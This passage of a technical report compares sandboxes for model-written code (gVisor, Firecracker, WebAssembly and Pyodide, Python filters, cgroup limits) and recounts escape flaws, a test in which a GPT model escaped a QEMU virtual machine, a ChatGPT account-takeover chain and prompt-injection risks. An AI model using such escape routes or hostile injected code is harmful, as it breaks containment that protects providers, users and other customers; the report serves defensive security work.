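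CVE-2026-96812, a flaw in the Gofer published two weeks earlier and rated 8.8, was worse for the host because it let an attacker run code there as root without first taking over the Sentry. An attacker therefore doesn't always need two flaws to escape gVisor. However, the attack required a specially prepared container image and a host with an optional kernel feature turned on. A chat user normally can't supply the image, but a customer of a cloud platform often can.

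The older flaws were mostly less serious. One from 2018 let attackers rename files on the host, because the filter on the Sentry allowed a call it should have blocked. Others could crash a sandbox or help outsiders track a device. A flaw in runsc gave unprivileged users access to restricted files, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) rates it 7.8 on the older of two severity scales. None of the nine records describes an attacker who took over the Sentry and then broke through the host's kernel.

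Some information can leak between sandboxes without any such break. gVisor does not protect against attacks that exploit the processor's behaviour, such as Spectre, and relies on the host to defend against them. It also saves memory by relying on the host for many file operations instead of keeping separate copies. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a study of leaks through the memory where the host keeps recently read files, points out that two gVisor sandboxes have separate kernels but may still share the host's copy of a file. One customer's code might then be able to work out which shared files another customer's code has been reading. A provider can reduce this risk by giving customers separate copies of those files, but this uses some of the memory that gVisor saves.

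## Firecracker microVMs

gVisor replaces Linux with a kernel that Google wrote for the purpose. A microVM keeps Linux but gives each sandbox its own copy, and relies on the processor to separate that copy from the host. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand, and released it as open source in November 2018. Lambda had previously used separate virtual machines for each customer, according to the launch post, AWS's *Firecracker*. That kept customers apart, but AWS could not make ordinary virtual machines start and scale quickly enough, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). By 2020 Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month for Lambda and for AWS's container service, Fargate, as Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020),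 in *Firecracker*, the paper that describes its design, reported.

### Guest mode, KVM and the monitor

A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system, including its own kernel. Modern Intel and AMD processors can run it in guest mode, where the guest kernel can use the same privileged instructions as any other kernel, but they affect only the virtual machine. When the guest tries something that needs the host, such as using a disk, the processor leaves guest mode and hands control to the host's kernel, which is called an exit.

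KVM is the part of Linux that manages guest mode. It maps each guest's addresses only to memory the host has assigned to that guest. KVM handles many exits itself and passes the rest to the monitor, an ordinary program on the host that creates the virtual machine and emulates its devices. Firecracker is a monitor, and each microVM on a host runs in its own Firecracker process.

If the Python script from earlier opens the sales spreadsheet inside a microVM, its system call goes to the guest kernel, and the processor stays in guest mode. The guest kernel checks the script's permissions and finds the file on its virtual disk. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns them without help from the host. Otherwise, it writes a request for the disk blocks to memory it shares with Firecracker and signals the virtual disk. The signal causes an exit, and KVM notifies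 Firecracker, which reads the blocks from a file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory.

In a container, the host's kernel interprets the file path a script supplies. With Firecracker, the guest kernel does this, and the host's kernel receives only Firecracker's request to read part of a file. A bug in Linux's path lookup, OverlayFS or Unix sockets therefore gives the attacker control of the guest kernel, which serves one session.

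### What Firecracker leaves out

Emulated devices are one of the main ways out of a virtual machine. The guest chooses what to send to a device, and the monitor has to interpret it. If the monitor's code for a device has a bug, the guest may be able to corrupt the monitor's memory and run code on the host, so emulating fewer devices reduces the risk.

QEMU, an older and more general monitor, imitates USB controllers, sound cards, displays and much else, because it has to run almost any operating system. Firecracker was designed for Linux guests, which originally had only a network card, a disk, a serial port for text output, a channel to the host, and just enough of a keyboard controller to shut the machine down. AWS's developers started from crosvm, a monitor by Google, and removed more than half of its code, according to Browserbase, a company that hosts web browsers for AI agents. Firecracker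 can't share a host folder directly with the guest, which is how Microsoft handled Copilot's uploads. The provider has to send a file in over the network or put it on a virtual disk.

A test by the security company Trail of Bits, described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), supports the case for fewer devices. An engineer asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber model to escape from a QEMU virtual machine and counted three successes, although the first crashed the host before the model could finish. The second used flaws in a library that gives virtual machines a network connection, and the third combined flaws in that library, QEMU and KVM. Against Firecracker, the model did not escape, but it crashed the host through Linux flaws that already had fixes. On a host shared by several customers, such a crash would stop every customer's session. The Firecracker test used one machine and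 a limited amount of time, and the engineer thinks the model might have escaped with more time.

### The jailer

An attacker who takes over Firecracker through a flaw in an emulated device has escaped the virtual machine but controls only one process on the host. A companion program called the jailer, which AWS describes as a second line of defense, is meant to confine that process. It restricts Firecracker's view of the file system to a private folder, places it in its own namespaces and control groups, and switches to an unprivileged account before starting it. Firecracker then applies seccomp filters to its own threads. The attacker needs another flaw, in the host's kernel or in the confinement, to reach anything else.

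Operators can weaken this second line of defense without noticing. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five sandbox products on one server, including the self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox service for AI agents. E2B's Firecracker process ran as root on the host with every capability. Its seccomp filter was active and allowed 55 system calls, but an attacker who took over the process would have had far more power than AWS's design intends.

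### The 2020 goals and measurements

*Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) quotes in full the six goals AWS set for Lambda's isolation system. Different customers' programs must be safe on the same hardware. One machine must hold thousands of them with little waste, and each should run almost as fast as it would without a virtual machine. Ordinary Linux programs must work unchanged, and starting and cleaning up must be quick. The host must also be able to allocate more memory and processor time than it has, because few programs use everything they are allowed. Firecracker does this partly by taking memory from the host only when the guest first uses it.

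Firecracker's specification sets a maximum boot time of 125 milliseconds and a maximum memory overhead of 5 MiB for a microVM with one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, summarises the 2020 paper's results as a boot time of about 125 milliseconds and an overhead of about 3 MB.

Agache and colleagues measured startup time until the guest kernel launched its first program, which in the test only reported that it had started. A hosted interpreter still has to start Python and load its data-analysis libraries. The memory figure covers only Firecracker itself, not the guest kernel, the libraries or the user's data, which usually use much more memory.

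Browserbase estimates that running programs in Firecracker adds about 2% to 8% overhead compared with no virtual machine. Disk and network performance is weaker. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that Firecracker handles disk requests one after another, which makes it slower than QEMU, and that its emulated network card is slower than real hardware. AWS has since added optional PCI-based device connections, which can move data faster.

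### gVisor and Firecracker on the same server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran two jobs in E2B, which uses Firecracker, and in gVisor, 100 times each. The light job printed a line of text. The heavy one started Python and imported pandas and NumPy, two data-analysis libraries, much as a hosted interpreter would. They recorded the system calls that Firecracker and gVisor's Sentry made to the host kernel.

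| Measure | Firecracker (E2B) | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Different host system calls, light job | 13 | 33 |
| Different host system calls, heavy job | 13 | 41 |
| All host system calls, light job | 15,652 | 74,592 |
| All host system calls, heavy job | 16,658 | 1,300,859 |
| System calls that the filter allows | 55 | 84 |
| Risky kernel features that sandboxed code could reach, out of 14 | 7 | 5 |

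The heavy job hardly changed Firecracker's use of the host, because the guest kernel did the additional work. The Sentry made about 13,000 host calls for each heavy run. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that the totals depend on where they attached their recording tool and are not a security result. They did not measure speed, but the totals and the way the two systems work suggest that a program that opens thousands of small files should run faster in Firecracker. Its guest kernel can often answer from memory, while gVisor has to intercept every request. Pure arithmetic should show little difference.

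Firecracker's 13 system calls understate its use of the host's kernel. KVM is part of that kernel and handles many exits without a new system call from Firecracker, so the tool did not count them. The last row overstates use of the host's kernel. Code in E2B could reach seven features that attackers have used against Linux, but it normally reached the guest's own copies.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. They found that gVisor's developers continuously fuzz it in public, testing it with automatically generated inputs, and that no microVM in their study had equivalent testing. Between May 2024 and May 2026, they counted two published flaws in Firecracker and three in gVisor. Both Firecracker flaws concerned the boundary with the host, while none of the gVisor flaws did. The more serious gVisor flaws of September and October came after their count.

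### Starting from a saved machine

A provider can avoid most of the start-up delay by booting one microVM, loading Python and the usual libraries, and saving a snapshot to disk. The snapshot contains the guest's memory and the state of its processors and devices, and Firecracker can create each new session from it. The host loads parts of the saved memory only when the guest uses them, so a session can begin before most of its memory is loaded.

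Every session then starts with identical memory, including the stored state from which a random number generator calculates each number. Sessions that start with the same state produce the same supposedly random numbers. This does little harm when a script picks a sample of sales records, but it is serious when a program creates passwords or encryption keys, because one customer could generate the same values as another by running the same code.

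Firecracker gives the guest an identifier that changes on every snapshot restore, and Linux kernels from version 5.18 onward add fresh randomness to their random number generator when they detect the change. E2B's guest kernel in the 2026 tests was version 6.1, which is recent enough. This protects programs that request random numbers from the kernel each time, as Python's *secrets* module does, but not Python's *random* module, which keeps its own state after it loads. The provider has to reseed that module after each restore, or take the snapshot before starting Python and accept a slower start.

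If an access key is in memory when the provider takes a snapshot, every session restored from that snapshot contains the key. These sessions also run the old guest kernel until the provider makes a new snapshot, even if the provider has updated everything else.

### Flaws that cross the boundary

Giving each session its own kernel addresses the main objection to containers, because an attacker who breaks that kernel gains only their own session. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel flaws over a two-year period in which Firecracker had two. Most of those kernel flaws would be useless for attacking a microVM's host.

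Some would not be, because the host's kernel runs underneath every guest. An attacker can reach it directly through KVM, or by first taking over Firecracker.

The two Firecracker flaws of 2026 were hard for a chat user to exploit. CVE-2026-5747, with a severity of 8.7, let a guest write outside the memory it should have used. AWS warned that someone with root in the guest could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host, though running code also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The flaw was in the PCI connection, which is off by default but can be turned on for faster disks, so operators who had kept the default were not affected. The flaw affected no AWS service, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), which thanks Anthropic for reporting it.

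The other flaw let a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, cause the jailer to overwrite files elsewhere on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov class this as an escape. But the attacker needed an account on the host and permission to write in the jailer's folders, so code inside a microVM could not have exploited the flaw on its own. Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix it, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) links to both.

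The more worrying flaw this year was in KVM. ITScape, published in June, was a flaw in how KVM emulates interrupt hardware on Arm processors, and it let a guest reach the host's kernel (Simmons 2026, *How to defend ARM64 cloud infrastructure from ITScape*). Because KVM is part of the host's kernel, an attacker who succeeds there does not have to get past the jailer. Firecracker has made the affected device available since version 1.13.0, and earlier versions, up to 1.12.1, do not contain it (Nanos 2026, *When the bug is real but the path isn't*). CVE-2026-5747 also begins with version 1.13.0, so earlier versions, which had fewer features, were safer from both flaws.

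Two later KVM flaws affected machines that allow nested virtualization, which is running one virtual machine inside another. Januscape, disclosed on 6 July, affected Intel and AMD processors. A published demonstration let a guest crash its host, and Arnold (2026) warned in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* that a full exploit might exist. Zapscape followed in August. The researcher who published it said the exploit code was unsuitable for immediate use against cloud services, and The Hacker News reported no known attacks.

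A provider can block Januscape by not offering nested virtualization to guests, and a hosted interpreter rarely needs it. However, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that unprivileged code in Arrakis, a microVM product that uses a different monitor, could open the interface to nested virtualization.

Most of these attacks also require root or control of the guest kernel. If an interpreter runs the model's code as an ordinary user, the attacker must first gain that access, but Arrakis and another microVM product, Microsandbox, ran code as root by default. A separate kernel for each session therefore solves much of the shared-kernel problem, provided the operator patches the host kernel as quickly as a container operator should.

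### Neighbours on one processor

Two microVMs on the same host may also share a processor, which can leak information even if Firecracker and KVM have no bugs. To save time, processors guess what a program will do next and start the work early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its internal memory. Another program can sometimes work out the data behind those traces by timing its own operations. Such attacks are called side-channel attacks, and Spectre is the best-known family.

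AWS listed protection against such leaks among its goals. Weissman and colleagues tested this protection on an Intel server by running published demonstration attacks between pairs of microVMs. They concluded that Firecracker offers little protection of its own. One attack leaked data between microVMs but not between the same two programs running directly on the host. AWS recommends turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, but doing so did not stop this attack. A standard Linux protection on the host did stop it. Most versions of Linux enable that protection by default, but AWS's guide for operators did not mention it. Some Spectre attacks worked even with all of AWS's recommended settings.

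In these tests, the researchers also controlled the victim, which repeatedly handled a known secret. Reading a stranger's spreadsheet on a busy server would be much harder. AWS told the researchers that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker alone doesn't provide this protection and planned to update its advice.

The problem affects certain AMD processors as well as old Intel chips. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes a leak on the AMD chips through which one virtual machine could read another's memory one bit at a time, if the victim had recently used that memory.

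The dependable protection against side channels is to never let two customers share a core, but then fewer sessions fit on a host. Turning off simultaneous multithreading alone can reduce a processor's capacity by up to 30%, according to Weissman and colleagues. AWS turns it off for Lambda, though customers' programs still take turns on the same cores. Side channels are a weak reason to choose between Firecracker and gVisor, because both leave this defense to the host.

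### Graphics processors

Firecracker does not let a guest use the host's graphics processor, which programs need to train neural networks at a reasonable speed. Connecting one would give sandboxed code direct access to a large and complicated device. The host would also have to reserve all the guest's memory in advance, which conflicts with AWS's goal of promising guests more memory than the machine has.

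Providers that need GPUs can use a monitor such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, which can give a virtual machine direct access to one. gVisor instead forwards selected requests from the sandboxed code to NVIDIA's driver on the host. This doesn't require a virtual machine, but it exposes part of a large driver to that code. Interpreters used only for simple work such as spreadsheet arithmetic don't need a GPU.

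### Hosted sandboxes that use microVMs

Several companies that rent out sandboxes for model-written code document their use of microVMs. Northflank says on its site that it uses Firecracker, including for running AI code. E2B does too, and publishes the software so that customers can run it themselves. Vercel Sandbox, Deno Sandbox and Fly.io's Sprites also run customers' code in microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for Macs, cites the documentation of all three.

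These products mostly serve developers, who send them code from their own AI agents. Among the chat assistants, Claude uses gVisor, and OpenAI does not name a monitor in its description of its containers.

A customer who knows that a service uses Firecracker doesn't know how well the service maintains it. In May 2026, E2B's self-hosted software still installed version 1.14.1 by default, almost seven weeks after AWS had fixed CVE-2026-5747 in 1.14.4. The vulnerability matters only if the operator has turned on the PCI connection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine which version E2B's own hosted service used.

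## WebAssembly runtimes in the browser and on the server

Containers, gVisor and Firecracker all let the sandboxed program make system calls, but differ in which kernel handles them. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browser makers developed so that code from languages such as C and Rust could run in web pages. A WebAssembly runtime translates the instructions for the host's processor and runs them. Every major browser includes a runtime, and others, such as Wasmtime, run on servers.

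### One block of memory and a list of imports

A WebAssembly program, or module, normally has one block of memory. It refers to each location by its distance from the start of the block, so it cannot refer to an address outside it. If the block is *m* bytes long and an instruction tries to read *n* bytes from position *a*, the runtime stops the module unless *a* + *n* ≤ *m*. A module can request a larger block, up to a maximum that the host program can set.

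The runtime keeps the module's instructions and return addresses outside the module's block of memory. A return address records where a function goes when it finishes. A memory error in compiled C code can still corrupt the module's own data, but it can't overwrite a return address, which is a classic way to take over an ordinary program.

A WebAssembly module can calculate by itself, but for everything else it calls imports, which are functions supplied by the surrounding program. The module lists the imports it needs, and the surrounding program decides what each one does. If the only import returns the contents of one spreadsheet, the module can read that spreadsheet and no other file. Docker's default seccomp filter is far looser because it permits most Linux system calls.

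The runtime itself can have bugs. In 2023 Wasmtime's developers fixed an error in how it compiled memory accesses, which had let a module read and write outside its block of memory. But the WebAssembly sandbox escapes in 2025 and 2026 that matter most for hosted interpreters came through the imports, which each application's developers choose.

### The sales script in a browser tab

Compilers can turn Rust directly into WebAssembly. Python programs need a full interpreter because they can create new code while they run (Willison, 2026, *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*). Pyodide provides one for the browser. It is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly with a set of tools called Emscripten. A layer of JavaScript supplies the module's imports.

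An assistant could use Pyodide to add up the sales figures without uploading the spreadsheet.

1. The web page downloads Pyodide, and the browser compiles it. Pyodide's JavaScript sets up the module's memory and supplies the imports. Because the script uses pandas, Pyodide also downloads a version of pandas built for WebAssembly.
2. The user picks the spreadsheet. The browser lets the web page read that one file, and JavaScript copies it into a small file tree that exists only in the tab's memory.
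3. The script opens the spreadsheet. Python calls the C library, as it would in a container, but here the C library is part of the module. Where it would normally make a system call, it calls an import. This is a JavaScript function that finds the spreadsheet in the tree and copies its contents into the module's memory.
4. pandas adds up the columns inside that memory.
5. The script prints the totals, and another import passes the text to the web page. If the model is to explain the result, the web page sends the text to the provider.

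The kernel on the user's computer reads the spreadsheet once, when the user picks it, and the script never sends the kernel a request. The provider only needs to receive what the script prints.

### The user's account as the target

Running code in the browser protects the provider's host. A script that uses too much memory crashes the user's tab, and a hostile user who breaks out of the browser reaches only their own computer. Prompt injection becomes more dangerous, though, because any code it leads the model to write runs on the victim's computer, in the browser that holds the victim's logins.

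Pyodide includes a bridge that lets Python use anything the surrounding JavaScript can. If an assistant ran Pyodide directly in its main web page, the Python code could read the chat on the screen. It could also send requests to the assistant's servers, and the browser would attach the cookies that keep the user signed in. The code would also run inside the user's network, which may belong to a company whose internal servers accept requests from any machine that can reach them.

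An assistant can prevent much of this by putting the code in an iframe, a web page inside another, and marking it as sandboxed. The browser then treats the inner page as a different website and stops it from reading the outer one. Joshua Rogers points out on a personal blog that this protection fails completely if the iframe may run scripts and also keeps the outer page's identity, because its code can then remove the sandbox marking. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations host themselves, used both settings when it displayed HTML from a chat, and scripts in that HTML could run. GitHub's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via the HTML renedering view* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and lists version 0.6.5 as the fix.

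A web page can add a further restriction by giving the browser a content security policy, a list of the places the page may load scripts and images from or connect to. A strict policy can stop model-written code from sending a spreadsheet anywhere. Willison (2026) found that a policy at the top of an iframe's content stays in force even if untrusted scripts further down try to change it.

The browser also has a process sandbox. Chrome, for example, runs web pages in separate processes that have very few rights and must request files from the main browser process. An attacker who exploits a bug in the WebAssembly runtime therefore controls only a restricted process, much like an attacker who takes over gVisor's Sentry. This protects the user's computer, but not the user's account if hostile code gets into the assistant's own web page, because that page already has access to the account.

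### From a ChatGPT preview to private chats

Researchers at the company Parameter did this to ChatGPT in October 2026. ChatGPT can show model-written HTML as a small working web page, called a preview, in a sandboxed iframe at a different web address. As intended, the preview's scripts could not read the surrounding chat. The researchers escaped through an unrelated feature, according to *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026).

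ChatGPT's graphs used MathLive, a library for mathematical formulas, which ran in the main web page and listened for messages from other frames. Browsers let frames exchange messages even when they can't read each other's contents, and leave it to the receiver to check the sender. MathLive didn't check, and it placed content from the messages directly into ChatGPT's page.

The attack also got past ChatGPT's content security policy, which allowed scripts only from approved sites. YouTube was one of those sites, and the researchers found a way to make it return code of their choosing. The policy allowed that code because an allowlist accepts any script an approved site sends.

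An attacker could put all this into an ordinary shared conversation. If a signed-in user opened the link, the attacker could steal their private chats and act through their account. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October and rated it P1, a grade that bounty programmes generally reserve for the most serious reports. It paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap".

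In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that a flaw in the preview feature, by then patched, had let crafted content get around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to make data theft harder.

### Which assistants run code in the browser

Anthropic's first code-running tool for Claude, the analysis tool of October 2024, worked in the browser. It let Claude write JavaScript to clean and analyse a user's data, and Willison noted that the code ran on the user's own machine. In November 2025 Anthropic added a note to *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* saying it was replacing the tool with code execution, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic said it was making the change because the new tool can do the same analysis and also create files to download.

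ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot now have server-side sandboxes for analysing data and use the browser mostly for display. ChatGPT's previews follow what Willison calls the artifacts pattern, in which an assistant shows an interactive model-written application in a sandboxed iframe. The pattern is named after a Claude feature.

### Pyodide on a server

Pyodide also runs in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Several developers have used it there to run untrusted Python on servers without starting a virtual machine, relying on WebAssembly to confine the Python interpreter. But Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript, which leads to a confined web page in a browser, leads to an ordinary server process in Node.js. That process can normally read files, start other programs and read the passwords that operators store in its settings.

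| Product | Flaw and severity | How the code got out | What it gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, which automates office work | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Developers had blocked some dangerous functions but not every route to them | Commands with n8n's own privileges | Version 2.0.0 |
| Grist, a spreadsheet with Python formulas | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Python objects, C functions and an Emscripten function all offered routes | Commands on the server | Version 1.7.9 |
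| Terrarium, a sandbox for untrusted Python | CVE-2026-5752, 9.3 | A JavaScript object available to the Python code led to Node.js | Root inside the container | Version 1.0.1, the last release |

In all of these cases, the researchers used JavaScript functions that should have been out of reach, without having to break WebAssembly's memory rules. Emscripten, for instance, supplies an import that stands in for the C function that runs system commands. This import can't start a program in a browser, but it can in Node.js.

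n8n's developers had seen part of the danger. They had disabled Python's usual way of running commands and closed the bridge to JavaScript. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, got past this through a Python module that calls C functions directly, and again through an internal Pyodide function that runs code where the blocks don't apply. Both work for the security company Cyera, which reported the flaw on 27 October 2025. n8n fixed it on 24 December. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* lists every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 as affected.

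An attacker needed an account that could edit n8n's automated tasks. The attacker's commands usually ran inside n8n's container, but this gave little protection because the container also held n8n's database. Tokarev and Itach explain that an ordinary user could edit the database, become an administrator and gain access to every password and key that the organisation had stored in n8n.

In *Cellbreak*, Tokarev (2026) reported three ways for a malicious Grist document to escape the formula sandbox. Tokarev stresses the danger to hosted services that hold many customers' data, but notes that Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor and so was not exposed to these escapes. The flaw affected only operators who had chosen the Pyodide option. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier", and the suggested workaround was to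 switch to gVisor.

Grist's repair, released on 20 January 2026, runs Pyodide under Deno, an alternative to Node.js that denies access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it. Code can still reach the JavaScript side, but it normally has access to much less there. An operator can turn Deno off with one setting, which brings back the original risk. The repair may also need replacing. Willison reported that Cloudflare bought Deno in October 2026 and that Deno's developers will stop working on it after one more year of support. Node.js has a similar permission system, stable since January 2025, but it can only allow or block all network access.

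Terrarium is the closest of the three to a hosted interpreter. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published it as open source for running code from users or language models, according to The Hacker News. Terrarium gave the Python code a dummy version of the object that represents a web page in a browser. The dummy was an ordinary JavaScript object, so it inherited links to general-purpose functions through which code could reach Node.js.

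The attacker gains root in the Node.js process inside the container, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026). The official description calls this a "host process", but the attacker would need a further flaw to reach the host machine. Without one, they could still read files and passwords and contact databases on the container's network. CERT notified Cohere in February and published its note on 21 April. The note calls version 1.0.1 the patch, but the vulnerability record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026) lists 1.0.1 as affected. Cohere has archived Terrarium and will release no more patches, so anyone still using it should move to something else.

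An escape can do harm without running any commands on the server. Pydantic's mcp-run-python lets AI agents run Python through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but it left the JavaScript bridge fully open. According to GitLab's advisory database, code could replace the server's other tools, for instance swapping a file reader for one that also sends the files to an attacker. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2628* (2026) scores the flaw at 5.8 but calls it critical in its text. Permissions like Deno's would not prevent the replacement, because it happens entirely inside the JavaScript program, but they could limit where a malicious tool sends its data.

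LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, used to offer its own sandbox that ran Pyodide under Deno. It archived the sandbox in January 2026 and warned against using it in production. It now recommends sandbox services or the model providers' own interpreters.

### Filtering Python with Python

WebAssembly confines a whole interpreter from outside. Some products instead run ordinary Python and try to remove its dangerous parts. Before running the code, they usually parse it into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its operations, and reject it if it imports forbidden modules or uses forbidden names. They often also remove risky built-in functions.

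Such filters keep failing because Python objects are connected. Every object links to its type, each type links to its parent and child types, and some of those lead to the complete set of built-in functions. Code can therefore start from an empty list and reach a function that the filter removed. It can also assemble a forbidden name from pieces of text after the check, while it runs. The filter's author has to close every route, including any that a new library or Python version adds. Python's developers abandoned a restricted mode called rexec in 2003 because they could not readily fix its holes.

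After the Pyodide escape, Tokarev and Itach recommended moving to n8n's new design, which runs ordinary Python in a separate process called a task runner. n8n had made it the default in version 2.0.0, according to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*. But the task runner also relied on filtering, and at least four more flaws followed in 2026.

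GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) describes an escape published in February. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* attributes another escape to built-in Python objects that the sandbox had not restricted enough. Two more GitLab entries appeared on 16 June. *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) describes a way past the syntax check, and *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) describes an escape that let code run freely in the task runner's container.

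The damage these flaws could do depended on where the operator ran the task runner. By default it ran alongside n8n, and an escape could compromise the whole installation. If the operator ran it in its own container, an attacker might reach other tasks in the same runner but not n8n itself. Separating the runner was therefore useful even though the filter inside it kept failing.

Command filters have the same weakness. Snowflake's Cortex agent ran certain commands without human approval because its developers considered them safe. In March 2026, Willison described an attack, since fixed, that hid malicious code inside one of these commands.

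Pydantic's Monty is a new interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. Its developers avoid filtering by adding only the features they want sandboxed code to have. Willison found that its limits on time and memory worked as advertised. Most existing Python libraries are incompatible with Monty because they need far more of Python than it supports.

### Python in WebAssembly without JavaScript

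A server can also run Python in WebAssembly without Pyodide or JavaScript. In June 2026 Willison used coding models to compile MicroPython, a small version of Python for simple devices, into a 362 KB module that runs in Wasmtime. The surrounding program supplies a few narrow imports. The interpreter receives its next piece of code through one and returns the result through another, so variables survive between requests. Wasmtime caps the module's memory and can limit how many operations it performs.

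Willison is not a C programmer and could not fully vouch for the 78 lines of C that a model wrote to connect the parts. This is tolerable because a fatal mistake in that code should only make the module fail with an error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to break out and failed, but one model's attempt is weak evidence that the software is secure. Willison does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

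This is a sounder way to use WebAssembly on a server than running Pyodide in Node.js, because the code can call only a few functions written for the purpose. But MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library and can't run pandas. It suits short jobs, such as reformatting a table, better than the open-ended analysis that people expect from a chat assistant.

### Libraries, memory and speed

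Pyodide can run pandas, but not every Python library works in it without changes. Libraries written only in Python often do, while those with parts in C or Rust need a special build. Until 2026 Pyodide's maintainers had to build and host more than 300 of these themselves and review every new one by hand. Under *PEP 783*, a packaging standard, a library's own developers can now publish such builds on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, counted 28 libraries with such builds on PyPI by 13 June.

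Pyodide also can't start other programs in a browser. That rules out Bash and most of the other languages that ChatGPT's server-side sandbox offers.

Pyodide can use at most 4 GiB of memory because it runs on the 32-bit form of WebAssembly, in which memory addresses are numbers below 2³². OpenAI's containers offer up to 64 GB. A 100 MB spreadsheet should fit easily in Pyodide, but a 2 GB file probably would not, because pandas often needs several times a file's size in memory.

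Pyodide is also usually slower than ordinary Python. Python loops slow down most, because the interpreter itself runs as WebAssembly, while adding up a column in pandas slows down less. Pyodide normally uses a single processor core. With a small spreadsheet, the user will mostly notice the wait at the start, while the browser downloads the interpreter and its libraries. After that, the work uses none of the provider's computing time.

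## Limits on memory, processor time, disk and duration

When model-written code runs in a browser tab, a script that never stops wastes only the resources of the user's own computer. On a provider's host, it can take memory and processor time from other customers' sandboxes without escaping its own. Suppose the sales script combines two tables of 100,000 rows and mistakenly matches every row of one with every row of the other. The result has 10 billion rows and needs more memory than most hosts have. gVisor and Firecracker would both let the script try, because requesting memory is normal for a program.

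Denial of service means making a system unusable by exhausting its resources. Attackers do this on purpose, but it probably happens more often by accident in a hosted interpreter. Isolation restricts what a program can reach, while resource limits cap the memory, processor time, disk space and running time it can use, and the number of processes it can start. Firecracker gives each guest a set amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but the provider may have allocated its guests more in total than the machine has.

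### Control groups

Linux hosts usually enforce resource limits with cgroups, which ordinary containers also use. A cgroup is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel tracks and limits. Cgroups form a tree, and no group can exceed the limits of the group above it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. Code that gains the right to create cgroups inside its sandbox therefore can't use them to get more resources than the provider allowed.

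The provider puts each sandbox in its own control group (cgroup) on the host and writes the limits to that group's files. The same method works for a container's processes, a gVisor sandbox or a Firecracker process.

| Setting | What it caps | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| *memory.max* | Memory | The kernel tries to free some, then kills processes in the group |
| *memory.high* | Memory, less strictly | The kernel slows the group down and reclaims memory from it |
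| *cpu.max* | Processor time in each short period | The group waits for the next period |
| *pids.max* | Processes and threads | Attempts to start more fail |
| *io.max* | Reads and writes per second on each disk | Requests wait |

All five are unlimited by default, so a sandbox has no protection until the operator sets a value.

The memory cap covers a program's own data, the kernel's cached copies of files it has read, and some of the kernel's internal records and network buffers. When a group reaches *memory.max*, the kernel first tries to free memory, for instance by dropping cached files. If that isn't enough, it runs the out-of-memory killer, which kills one or more processes in that group only. In the sales example, Python would die, the model would receive an error message, and other customers would notice nothing. Killing one process can leave a sandbox half working, so operators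 can set the kernel to kill the whole group at once.

The Linux kernel documentation describes the kernel's memory accounting as "not completely water-tight" and says that usage can briefly exceed the *memory.max* cap. Swap, the disk space that Linux uses when memory is short, has a separate cap. If an operator sets only *memory.max* on a host with swap, a session that uses too much memory may slow disk access for everyone instead of being killed.

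*pids.max* caps the number of processes, mainly to defend against fork bombs, which are programs that keep starting copies of themselves. If every copy starts another, 20 rounds produce more than a million processes. A fork bomb usually uses up the host's process numbers before it reaches a memory limit, so Linux has a separate control for it. The cap also counts threads, the parallel strands of work within a process. Numerical libraries often start one thread per processor core, so a very low cap can break ordinary data analysis.

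*io.max* limits reads and writes separately, by bytes or by number of operations. To enforce write limits, the kernel has to track which group the data came from, because Linux normally keeps written data in memory and copies it to disk later. It can do this on five common file systems, including ext4 and XFS. On others, it attributes all delayed writes to the root group, which has no limits, so a write cap could be mostly ineffective.

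### Half a core for one minute

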